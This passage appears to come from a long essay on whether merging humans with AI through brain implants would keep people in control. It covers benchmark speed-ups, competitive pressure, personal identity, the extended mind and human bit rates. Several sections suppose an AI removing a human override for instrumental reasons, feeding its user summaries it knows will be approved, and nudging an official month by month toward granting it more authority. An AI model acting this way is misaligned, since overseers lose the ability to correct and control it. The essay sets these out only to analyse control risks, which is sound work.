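A recent benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), gives one possible value for T. It measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. Each model directed the same coding agent on eight research tasks. The benchmark compared the computing time the model needed to reach a given score with the time needed by the best human expert who had tried that task. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Among leading models, this efficiency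 has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

At that rate, a twofold human speed-up lasts three months and a tenfold one lasts about ten. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so a tenfold speed-up could last between about six and seventeen months.

The same benchmark also supports a much slower rate. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and looked only at the quality of each model's final result, they found that performance had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The table uses both rates, and its last row is the 1,000-fold increase in Musk's example.

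| One-time human speed-up | Lasts, if AI doubles every 3 months | Lasts, if AI doubles every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2½ years | 12 years |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. TasteVal is a narrow measure. Every task ran on a single processor and had a quick, reliable score, and the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The argument depends on how quickly AI is outgrowing human supervision, which nobody has measured.

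The calculation also assumes that an AI twice as capable takes twice as much supervising. That may be too pessimistic, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. If the supervision needed grew only with the square root of the AI's ability, all the times in the table would double. But a person who can't follow the AI's reasoning at all gains nothing by receiving more of it per second.

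A supporter of merger could rightly object that k need not stay fixed. The digital layer in Musk's picture is itself an AI, so it could improve as fast as any other, and the merged person's total ability would then double every three months too. But all the growth would be in the digital part, so the merged person would soon be, in effect, an AI system. Shulman thinks human enhancement could not keep up with advanced AI for "more than a few weeks or months", because research would rapidly improve the AI while brains stayed much the same.

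Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, in a passage quoted by a commenter on niplav's survey, report that the futurist Ray Kurzweil supported connecting brains to machines but expected it to keep people level with AI for only another couple of decades. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought merging was pointless because the biological part of the hybrid would be insignificant compared with the electronic part.

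*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that adding to the brain is a viable way to counter the progress of AI, and that this scales better than replacing parts of the brain because the brain's inherent limitations affect an add-on less. This may well be right about scale, but an add-on avoids those limitations only to the extent that the work happens outside the brain.

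### When the human is the slow part

An AI that is worse than people at a task limits what a human and an AI can do together. Once the AI overtakes people, niplav argues, the human becomes the limit, because the human thinks more slowly and the AI may have to translate increasingly alien ideas into concepts a person can grasp.

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, of which 90 can go to an AI and 10 are spent on decisions that the person insists on making. An AI that works 1,000 times as fast finishes its share in about five minutes. The person still needs ten hours, or five if they merge with a computer through an implant that doubles their speed. A rival firm that gives the AI all 100 hours of work finishes in six minutes, so it completes about 50 jobs in the time the merged worker takes to complete one. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the merged worker saves only about five minutes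 per job, and the rival completes about 500 jobs for each one the merged worker completes.

Cost is another reason humans might be left out. In TasteVal, runs led by a human expert cost an average of $9,123, including salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5.

Whether the rival firm wins depends on what the humans did with their hours. Customers might accept a delay if it lets a person catch expensive mistakes. In some jobs, a person's opinion is also part of the product. An architect's AI could design a house in seconds, but asking the family who will live there would still make sense. The argument from competition is strongest where the AI makes decisions at least as well as a human would and nobody cares who makes them.

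Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost every social function, including economic labor, decision making and companionship. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people, and that this reason will weaken as machines take over the work. This can happen without any AI rebelling, as long as each employer chooses the cheaper or faster option.

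The pressure to replace humans may be strongest in war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders who compare human operators with faster and potentially cheaper AI systems will inevitably decide to replace the humans. Soldiers with implants would presumably be replaced too, unless the implants closed most of the gap with AI.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI, and that these teams could beat unaided workers even if their output drifts from human values. A merged person would be a very close team of this kind. They could outperform their colleagues for years, but that success would not be evidence that the human half was in charge.

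In his slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Trent McConaghy, who advocates merger, describes a person whose silicon part grows from much weaker than the biological part to much stronger. "Remember, it's all still you!" he tells the audience. He predicts that the market and the risk from AI will push performance from a combination of biology and silicon to a "pure silicon stack". McConaghy presents this as human superintelligence, but the final version has no biological part, and the slides don't explain how the original person's wishes would survive the change to pure silicon.

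### Why an AI might remove the override

Competition could exclude people even if every AI were perfectly obedient. An AI with its own goals would have another reason to remove the human part.

Suppose that a merged person can override the AI and will do so with probability p. Measured by the AI's own goals, let U be the value of carrying on with its plan, and V the value of what the person would make it do instead. By removing the override, the AI gains

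p × (U − V).

If p is 10 percent, U is 100 and V is 20, the gain is 8. The AI therefore has a reason to remove the override whenever it would lose less than 8 by doing so, even if it doesn't dislike people. The same reasoning applies to a very wide range of goals, so alignment researchers call such behavior a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning a step that helps with almost any aim. Bostrom drew the general conclusion, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences."

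A better interface could give the AI more to gain from shutting the person out, if the faster link lets them step in more often. The AI could shut them out without harming anyone. It could learn which summaries the person tends to approve and supply those, or, if the link can also write to the brain, influence what the person wants.

A merger would give some protection if the AI could not function without its human, since the human's override would then be very hard to remove. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the broader claim that people will always be able to intervene at some checkpoint, because a superintelligence will depend on them for resources or because they can switch it off. It finds this unconvincing, since a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help and would anticipate attempts to shut it down. Designers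 would have to deliberately make an AI depend on a human brain, and competitors would have a strong incentive not to.

However, this objection assumes that AI systems are maximizers, which always look for the action that scores highest on their goal. niplav makes this assumption because the mathematical descriptions of other kinds of AI were unsatisfactory. An AI that carried out instructions within limits, and placed no value on finishing a task against its user's wishes, might leave the override alone. niplav allows for this exception but calls the exact design of such an AI an open problem. The argument is therefore strong against using merger to control an AI that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal, but much weaker as a prediction about every AI that anyone might connect to a brain.

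### What a testable proposal would need

These disputes are hard to settle because the proposals are so vague, as niplav and Robert Long both complained. A testable proposal would at least state which decisions pass through the human, what happens when the human and the AI disagree, and what result would count as failure. Researchers could then test for effective control fairly directly, for example by tossing a coin to assign each participant one of two plans, paying them only if that plan goes ahead, and keeping the assignment secret from the AI. If the merged system nearly always carries out the assigned plan, even when the AI favored the other one, the person has effective control over that choice. The person has no effective control if the system carries out the AI's favorite regardless of the coin toss, however strongly they feel that they decided. Musk and Altman have not described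 a merger in enough detail for anyone to design such a test.

The vagueness also limits the critics, who can show that particular versions of merger fail but not that every version would. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it possible in principle to extend a brain with a prosthesis that has the same basic architecture and gradually integrates with it, and that the person might stay roughly human and keep their original values. Such a prosthesis would add thinking that belongs to the same kind of mind, not just a faster way to communicate with a computer. Nobody is close to building one, and it would still have to compete with AI systems that designers could build without copying a brain.

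### Using the head start for research

The most promising reply is to accept that any human advantage would be temporary and use it for alignment research. If people with implants became clever enough to work out how to make AI safe, they would not need to keep pace with it forever. The constant-factor objection would then be much weaker, since a few good years might be enough. So would the argument from competition, provided that the researchers finished before AI-only rivals pulled ahead. The researchers would also need no new kind of interaction with the AI, because they would work out the new method themselves. This use of interfaces is also easier to specify, since psychologists could at least try to measure whether the researchers had become cleverer.

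Shulman thinks any value interfaces have here must come mainly from better early decisions of this sort. But he expects people to get little out of the available enhancements before advanced AI arrives. Much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, so an adult brain may be hard to improve, and genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect.

Even a committed supporter's timeline has humans losing control before they can be upgraded. The technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued in *We have to Upgrade* (2023) that there is no good outcome for humans unless they become superintelligent themselves. He guessed that upgrading people would take about 15 years, with very large error bars, and that humans had about 6 years of control left. Counting from March 2023, that puts the loss of control in 2029 and the upgrade in 2038. McCaleb concluded that more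 people should work on interfaces. A commenter who had started a neuroscience PhD to enhance human intelligence, but had come to think substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away, preferred to work on delaying the loss of control. That seems the more natural response to a nine-year gap, especially since almost four of McCaleb's six years have already passed.

AI could shorten the wait by helping with the science, as McCaleb hopes. But an AI that could quickly work out how to enhance a human brain might also be able to do much of the alignment research, leaving it unclear what enhanced humans would add. TasteVal gives some idea of what they might still contribute. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to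 check. The experts' habit is useful, but it comes from good research training and doesn't require an implant.

Implants would also make the people building more powerful AI smarter, so niplav sees an advantage for alignment if a company such as Neuralink gains a strong lead and supplies only organizations that work on alignment. That would conflict with Musk's plan for wide access. niplav also wonders whether the builders lack intelligence. Most of them are already very intelligent, and if they are still doing something they would regret on reflection, they may need something more like wisdom, which nobody knows how to provide with an implant.

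### Requiring a human part

Governments could also require by law that people stay involved. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI systems stay under direct human control and owe people duties like those of a professional adviser: to be loyal, to be open about what they are doing, and to get informed consent for important decisions.

A legal requirement for human review directly answers the argument from competition. If every firm has to spend ten hours reviewing each job, a firm that hands everything to its AI is breaking the law and no longer has a legitimate advantage. Implants would then become valuable again, because a firm that could do the same review in five hours would finish almost twice as many jobs as its competitors. By reducing the time needed to comply, interfaces might also make the rule easier to keep in place. This seems to be the best role for them in the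 debate, although the law would require only a human reviewer, who could use a keyboard instead of an implant.

The rule would have to last, though, and apply nearly everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing economic power to influence governments and public opinion, and so gain more economic power. Countries also compete with one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* nevertheless gives a reason for hope: even enemies may prefer to face human commanders, because fully autonomous weapons without any human compassion would be more dangerous to both sides. Shulman suggests that if brain-computer interfaces could show whether someone was telling the truth, American and Chinese leaders could use them to check each other's sincerity about a treaty on advanced AI.

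A legal requirement to involve a human doesn't guarantee that the human contributes anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a person may approve decisions without being able to evaluate them, and that an organization may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterward. Its recommendations include strict limits on what an AI may do, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures, none of which requires a connection to anyone's brain. And if the law requires a person's signature, an AI with other goals still has an incentive to get the signature by working around that person's judgment.

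### An AI that already wants the link

Finally, an AI might have a reason to keep a human connected to it. In the formula for removing the override, U was greater than V because the AI and the person had different goals. If they have the same goals, and the AI predicts that the person will usually step in when it has made a mistake, then V is greater than U and the AI would be worse off removing the override. This answers the objection about incentives but not the one about competition, because an aligned AI that waits for its human would still be slower than one that doesn't.

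But the reply depends on the AI already being aligned, which merger was supposed to achieve. In another comment, quoted below niplav's survey, Shulman argued that creating an aligned AI through a brain interface basically requires having an aligned AI to link with, "and so is superfluous". If people wanted such a link later, the aligned AI could provide it.

There may be a little middle ground between these positions. An AI could be aligned well enough to tolerate correction but still be wrong about many details, and a fast link to a person might help correct them. niplav would count that link as an extra safeguard on top of a genuine solution.

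## The case that merger would replace the person who decides

In the objections so far, the person and the AI are separate parties, and the AI either outpaces the person or disables the person's override. People could also lose control without any conflict. The override would still work, but the person who agreed to the merger might no longer exist to use it, or might have come to want whatever the AI proposed.

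### Would the original person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises the first possibility in *Artificial You* (2019). According to the Library of Congress (2025), the book begins in 2045 at a "Center for Mind Design" that sells brain upgrades such as Human Calculator, which gives customers mathematical genius, and Hive Mind, which lets them experience the thoughts of loved ones. The most ambitious product is Merge, a bundle that *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes as a series of enhancements that gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

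Schneider does not oppose enhancement itself. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Horgan asked how she could call herself a transhumanist and still doubt that uploading a mind to a computer would make anyone immortal. She replied that transhumanists think greater intelligence and much longer lives are desirable. She doubts whether the person who sought them would still exist to enjoy them.

In philosophy, a thing's essential properties are those it must have for as long as it exists. If a person gives up an essential property to become superintelligent, that person stops existing, and the superintelligent being is somebody else. Schneider argues that because philosophers disagree about which properties are essential to a person, a customer can't know whether Merge would improve their life or end it.

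Two of the theories she discusses matter most here. According to the psychological continuity theory, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they inherit enough of the earlier person's memories, beliefs and character, whatever their brain is made of. According to the bodily continuity theory, which Schneider calls brain-based materialism, a person is their living brain and body, so replacing the brain with silicon ends the person however good the copy is. Turner and Schneider also discuss a narrative theory, which adds to psychological continuity the requirement that people be able to put their lives together into a story. Here is roughly how each theory applies to Merge and to a more modest device.

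| Theory | Moving all mental functions to the cloud | Adding an AI link to an intact brain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | The person survives if memories, beliefs and character carry over | The person survives unless the link changes these drastically |
| Bodily continuity | The person dies | The person survives |
| Narrative | The person survives if they can still make sense of their life as one story | Unclear if the AI writes the story for them |

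Some philosophers instead think a person is an immaterial soul, in which case nobody knows how to check whether the soul has moved to the cloud. Others think there is no self, so there is nobody to survive or die.

Many supporters of merger, including Ray Kurzweil, favor patternism, a version of the psychological continuity view which holds that a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain. Kurzweil compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), a book excerpt published in Nautilus, Schneider responds with the plot of a science-fiction novel. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumor, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up as the android, but he climbs out of the scanner still with his tumor. The android has the same pattern and also believes that it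 is Jake. They can't both be Jake, so having his pattern isn't enough to make the android him.

A patternist could add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. This rules out the android as the same person, but it doesn't clearly rule out a patient who receives one chip a year. *Artificial You*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that the amended theory provides no principled line between uploading and gradual, minor enhancement. Schneider describes the same difficulty in *The Future of the Mind*. Someone adds a chip for working memory, years later another for the internet, and so on, and it is hard to see at which chip they would stop being themselves.

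An experiment probably wouldn't settle whether the patient survives. Schneider thinks researchers could test whether chips support consciousness by replacing a small part of the brain and asking whether the patient notices anything missing. But a successor with all of the patient's memories would believe they were the patient whether or not they were. She therefore recommends "metaphysical humility" about such enhancements. Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers disclose the controversy, as drug companies disclose medical risks, and provisionally advise people to choose biological enhancements over ones that replace brain tissue.

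This is a good argument against buying Merge, but a much weaker one against the digital layer that Musk describes, which would leave the cortex in place. It also isn't quite an argument about control. In the novel, the android takes over Jake's legal identity and possessions. If it also has his wishes, his affairs will go much as he wanted, even though he no longer runs them. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that uploaded people would differ so much from biological ones that they would form a new species. If such beings ran the world, they might respect human wishes for a while, but humans would not be in control.

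Conversely, someone can survive according to every theory in the table and still lose control, because their judgment has changed. Postan (2020), in *Narrative Devices*, distinguishes numerical identity (whether this is the same person) from identity in the sense of what someone is like. Patients with brain devices who report feeling like a different person usually mean the second. For control, what someone is like matters more, since it includes what they want and which arguments they find convincing.

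### The reply that minds already extend into tools

A supporter of merger can reply that the AI could become a new part of the person without replacing any existing part. This reply has a serious philosophical defense that predates Neuralink and doesn't depend on brain surgery.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in one's head takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant could turn the shape as quickly as the button does, most people would probably call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Philosophers call their general rule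 the parity principle: if something outside the head does a job that would count as thinking inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

They then apply this to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They conclude that Otto himself is best regarded as a combination of a biological organism and outside resources.

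If Clark and Chalmers are right, Musk is wrong about what keeps AI separate from people. They consider the objection that Inga's brain has a much faster connection to her memory than Otto has to his notebook. They reply that the difference doesn't affect whether Otto has the belief, as long as he can easily get the information. So a phone could already be part of its owner, even if an implant with a thousand times the bandwidth might not be.

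Clark now applies the thesis to generative AI. In a 2025 article summarized in *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that AI systems can in principle be part of a person's extended thinking. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he predicts that people will "get used to this in the near future" as they use more personalized AI.

The thesis remains controversial. Gertler, a critic, considers the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim about thinking processes. Others have objected that being connected to a mind, however closely, doesn't make something part of one. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces this dispute back to the earliest responses. Even the original pair weren't equally convinced, and a footnote explains that Clark's name comes first because he believes the central thesis more strongly.

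Even if the thesis is true, an AI could be part of a person's mind without doing what the rest of that mind wants. Similarly, when a bakery merges with a supermarket chain, the two become one company, but the baker may have no say in what it sells.

### Testing a brain-linked AI against the conditions

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook that make it part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He automatically endorses what he reads there. And each entry is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past.

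A brain-linked AI would easily meet the condition of constant use and be easier to reach than a notebook. An occasional lost connection wouldn't matter, since people also lose access to their memories when they sleep.

Automatic endorsement is harder to judge. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* observes that a chatbot currently presents itself as a conversational partner, "not an extension of you, but an oracle you consult". Some users weigh its answers, so for them it is an adviser rather than part of their mind. If an implant delivered the same answer as a sudden thought, they might well endorse it automatically. But then the AI would become part of the person exactly when the person stopped checking it. Not checking is harmless with a notebook, which has no aims, but if the AI has aims of its own, the person loses their protection against them.

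The AI fails the condition of past endorsement because it produces answers that its user has never seen. Clark and Chalmers doubt that this condition is necessary, and Clark leaves it out of a later list, which Erler and Müller (2025) use in *AI as IA*. If a rival museum rewrote Otto's notebook every night, he would still carry it everywhere, read it easily and trust it completely. Without the condition, the thesis has the odd implication that he would then believe the Museum of Modern Art is at the rival's address. He would walk there without feeling that anyone had interfered. Clark and Chalmers say there is no categorical answer to whether Otto would believe what a tampered notebook contained. The answer hardly matters for control, because the rival museum decides where he goes either way.

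Users could keep the link and be required to check important answers, but this only works if a bad answer is likely to seem wrong to them. *Doom Researching* reports that Clark sensibly recommends something like this under the name "extended cognitive hygiene", which means being careful about which thinking to hand over. People do something similar with their own memories, which they trust until something seems wrong. But if the AI can out-argue its user, it can give a convincing reason for a bad answer as easily as for a good one, so the user's agreement is no longer evidence that the answer is good.

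Erler and Müller imagine a man called Theodore who always follows his AI's moral advice. On the extended mind thesis, the AI is part of Theodore, so he could say that he does the moral reasoning himself. Erler and Müller think it safer to design an AI that asks him questions and leaves him to work out the answer. Theodore would then keep practising his own judgment, although an AI with aims could still steer him by choosing the questions.

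It can also be unclear which part of a combined system extends the other. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. An app finds relevant passages in his writings and sends them to a language model, which writes the reply. They ask whether the stored writings are part of the model's extended thinking, as the notebook is part of Otto's. One difficulty is that Otto opens his own notebook, whereas the app, not the model, starts every search and receives every reply. One could equally well call the model an extension of the app. This is Smart's view, and his co-authors don't all agree on how much it matters.

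The same difficulty applies to a passive BCI, which responds to brain activity without waiting for a request. If the AI decides when to read the brain, what to do with the reading and when to intervene, it uses the person as Otto uses his notebook.

### Agreeing a little more each month

Suppose a city official with a brain-linked AI decides what share of building permits the AI may grant without human review. At first she thinks 20 percent is about right, while the AI is aiming for 80 percent. Each month it proposes raising the share by 5 percent of the gap between her current view and its target, and gives good reasons. The first proposal is 23 percent. She considers it, sincerely agrees and signs. After a few weeks, 23 percent seems normal to her, and she judges the next proposal against it.

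After n months, her view is

0.95ⁿ × (her original view) + (1 − 0.95ⁿ) × (the AI's aim).

She reaches 48 percent after a year and 77 percent after five, though no proposal is more than three points from what she already thinks.

The AI could do this through a keyboard and screen, without writing anything into her brain, but a brain link would help. Robert Long hoped that approval signals might teach an AI what people value, and the same signals would show it which proposals she was ready to accept. The proposals might also arrive while she was still making up her mind. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coined "midtended" for work with generative AI that falls between what a person directs from within and what an outside tool extends. An official in that position might not know whose idea the increase was, and experiments show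 that people can feel they caused things they didn't.

It is hard to say when she loses effective control. In any single month she has it, because if she had wanted to stay at 20 percent, the share would have stayed there. Over five years she has almost none. An official who began 20 points higher, at 40 percent, would end at 78 instead of 77, but if the AI had aimed for 10 percent instead of 80, she would have ended at about 10. The AI's aim counts for more than her original view from the fourteenth month, though nothing particular happens in that month.

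The damage occurs because she uses each accepted proposal as the standard for the next. If she had written down her original 20 percent and refused to go more than ten points above it, she would have stopped the AI in the fourth month. But that limit would also have prevented her from learning anything, and perhaps the AI had become so reliable that 80 percent was the right answer.

Education raises the same problem. A student may arrive at medical school believing that antibiotics cure colds and leave knowing that they don't. Her original view has no influence on the result, and nobody thinks she has lost control of her mind. So showing that someone's original view has faded can't be enough to show that she has lost control.

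A better test is to keep the facts the same and change the influencer's aim. A professor who wanted students to believe that antibiotics cure colds would have trouble, because the students' patients would have colds that lasted just as long with the drug as without it. The students' final view depends mostly on the facts, while the official's depends mostly on the AI's aim. The facts about building permits don't appear in the formula. In reality they would have some influence, since a badly built balcony might fall down, but they would have less if the AI was better at explaining away the collapse.

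Asking the official would not settle the matter. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that users are often uniquely placed to provide evidence on whether an AI extends their thinking, supports it or makes them harmfully dependent. But she would sincerely say that she had learned from experience, and she would say the same if the AI had led her to 10 percent.

By this test, most ordinary advice is fine. A financial adviser who earns a commission may steer a client toward the wrong fund, but the client can ask someone else and can see how much money is left. Erler and Müller think the same considerations about autonomy apply to human and AI advisers, which seems right in principle. In practice, they differ because a client spends time away from a human adviser, while a brain-linked AI could be present even when its user was wondering whether to trust it.

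Most habits also pass the test. Someone who takes up running may come to want to run, but nobody has gained control over the runner, because the habit has no aim that anyone could change. A habit that a casino designs for its customers fails the test.

Upbringing is the hardest case, because facts settle so few questions of value. If the parents had followed a different religion, the child often would have too, so by this test the parents had a great deal of control over what the child believed, and that seems true. People accept this control because children have to get their first values from somewhere, and because parents' influence usually weakens once children grow up and meet people who disagree. The official, by contrast, was already an adult with a view of her own, and the AI's influence on her grew every month she kept the link.

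## How much information a person can take in and give out

Musk thinks people are in danger because they communicate with machines too slowly. Whether he is right depends on how fast a person can take in information and act on it, which researchers have measured, and on how much information a person needs to stay in charge, which varies a great deal with what they are trying to control. The official who approved building permits, for example, needed very little bandwidth. Once a month she read a proposal and said yes or no, and a faster connection would not have helped her notice where the proposals were leading.

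### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses collect roughly a billion. According to The New York Times (2024), Meister wanted basic numbers about the brain for an introductory class and found that nobody had calculated this one.

The estimate counts only differences that matter to a task. When someone copies a manuscript on a keyboard, pressing a different key changes the text, so it counts as information. Pressing the same key a little harder doesn't, and neither does a yawn. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two per second, which gives

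2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The last factor is only one bit because English is predictable. Anyone who has read "what will be the next let" can supply the rest of the word. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down drastically when they have to type random characters. Most people also type more slowly than the typist in the example. Researchers in Finland found that 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, or about four bits per second.

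One might suspect that the typist thinks quickly and has slow fingers. Blindfolded cube solving, a competitive sport, separates the two, because the player first studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. In 2023 the American teenager Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 studying the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he needed 65 bits to know which one he had:

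65 bits ÷ 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s.

Cherry's hands had little to do in those seconds, yet the rate is close to the typist's. Blindfolded solvers also tend to spend about as long looking as moving. If slow hands were the limit, the moving would take much longer than the looking.

Cherry also had to remember what he saw, which might have slowed him down. But in another sport, players memorize a shuffled deck of cards and recall the order five minutes later. The 2018 record holder memorized a deck in 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so that is roughly 18 bits per second. So having to remember for much longer doesn't seem to slow people down.

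Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratory studies and competitions going back most of a century.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lights | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Rapid aimed arm movements | 10–12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
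| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects within half a second | 30–50 |

The highest rates are about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is only a rough figure. Some of the higher rates are probably overestimates. Zheng and Meister point out that the figure for speech still includes much of the redundancy that the typist's calculation removes. Bergey and DeDeo's newer estimate, which counts information in words rather than sounds, is about 13 bits per second, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

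Other estimates of the rate of conscious thought as a whole are also in the tens of bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists estimates of 40 and 52, and treats all such numbers as accurate to about an order of magnitude. The difference between 10 and 50 hardly matters for the argument about merger, because Musk's example of an improved human had a rate of 5,000.

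### Outer brain and inner brain

The billion bits per second of input come mostly from the eyes. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the retina, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about six million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion. The retina then compresses the picture. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry at most 100 million bits per second. Other researchers scaled up recordings from guinea pigs and got the 10 million mentioned earlier.

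By any of these figures, people use a tiny fraction of the information that reaches their eyes. In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, The Transmitter's interview with both researchers, Meister says the brain sifts through a billion bits every second to pick out the ten it will act on. Someone who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for a hundred years would collect less than four gigabytes, which fits on a thumb drive.

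Zheng and Meister therefore distinguish an "outer brain", which handles sensation and movement, from an "inner brain", which combines goals, memories and a small selection of the incoming data to decide what to do. The outer brain works in parallel, as when the retina processes every part of an image at once. The inner brain seems to do one thing at a time. A guest at a party can follow only one conversation, not five, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, even though examining them all at once would give a player an enormous advantage.

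Nobody knows why a whole person is limited to about 10 bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit that much, and the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, has about a billion neurons. Zheng and Meister suggest that early nervous systems evolved to steer an animal toward food, and an animal can only go in one direction at a time. Human thought may have inherited that design.

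Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for people's feeling that their thoughts are much richer than anything they can express. Because a person could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, it feels as if they could do them all at once, but they can only do them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just use a telephone.

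The prediction is plausible but untested. As Jiang (2026) acknowledges in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head, because they all come from people using their natural senses and muscles. The cause of the limit is also unknown, so an implant might be able to get around it.

Jiang nevertheless expects strong diminishing returns. A device with more electrodes could detect a word the user is considering or a movement the user is preparing. But the word may be one of several candidates, and people often cancel movements before making them. Until the user selects and confirms one, the device can make a good guess about what the user will do, but acting on that guess would not be carrying out the user's decision. Better guesses are still useful because they can save the user some selections and correct errors. As devices read more,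 though, the limit is increasingly how fast people make up their minds.

Extra electrodes can still be useful, because an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to recover a few bits reliably. Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that builds brain implants, compares a BCI to a speed camera, which has to take a detailed photograph to obtain the few characters on a license plate.

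### What the critics dispute

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, and Andrew Pruszynski replied to the estimate in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarizes their comment as saying that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thinking but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view occupies most neurons in the central nervous system. Someone who trips on a curb, for example, makes many rapid corrections without deciding to. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting these would produce "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

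The unconscious corrections that keep a person balanced are a good objection to the claim that the brain as a whole runs at 10 bits per second. They don't support Musk's argument, because people don't use them to control an AI. An AI that read these corrections at a million bits per second would learn a lot about the person's legs but almost nothing about what the person wanted it to do.

Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, question whether people process information at a fixed rate. They argue that earlier findings of a constant rate came from simple tasks with a few separate choices, so they studied tracking, where a person's movements follow something they see. The brain does almost no work for the predictable part of such a task, so they tried to isolate the part that responds to surprises. The information in that part rose as the task got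 harder. People can evidently process information faster when they need to, but there may still be a limit to how fast they can go.

Angle accepts the slow rate more or less as it stands. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he writes that a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could transmit everything they wanted to do over a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959. He objects to the conclusion that people therefore need only a slow interface. The body can do much more than the mind deliberately directs. Suppose that 14 major joints can each take 10 positions, and that they can change 10 times a second. To describe the person's posture would take

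14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s.

This measures how much there is to describe about a person's movements, including details they don't consciously choose, such as the angle of each knee while walking. It doesn't measure how much they decide, but it does show what they would lose if a machine accepted only their deliberate choices.

Angle imagines a carnival game in which a screen shows an animal and the player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each choice conveys only one bit of information. A paralyzed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, and the score might improve, but the player would have little to enjoy. For the same reason, Angle dislikes assistive devices in which an AI takes over most of a movement. He thinks they take away people's agency, by which he means being the driver of one's own actions rather than a passenger. He has a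 commercial interest in high-bandwidth implants, but the point seems right, and many patients would presumably agree.

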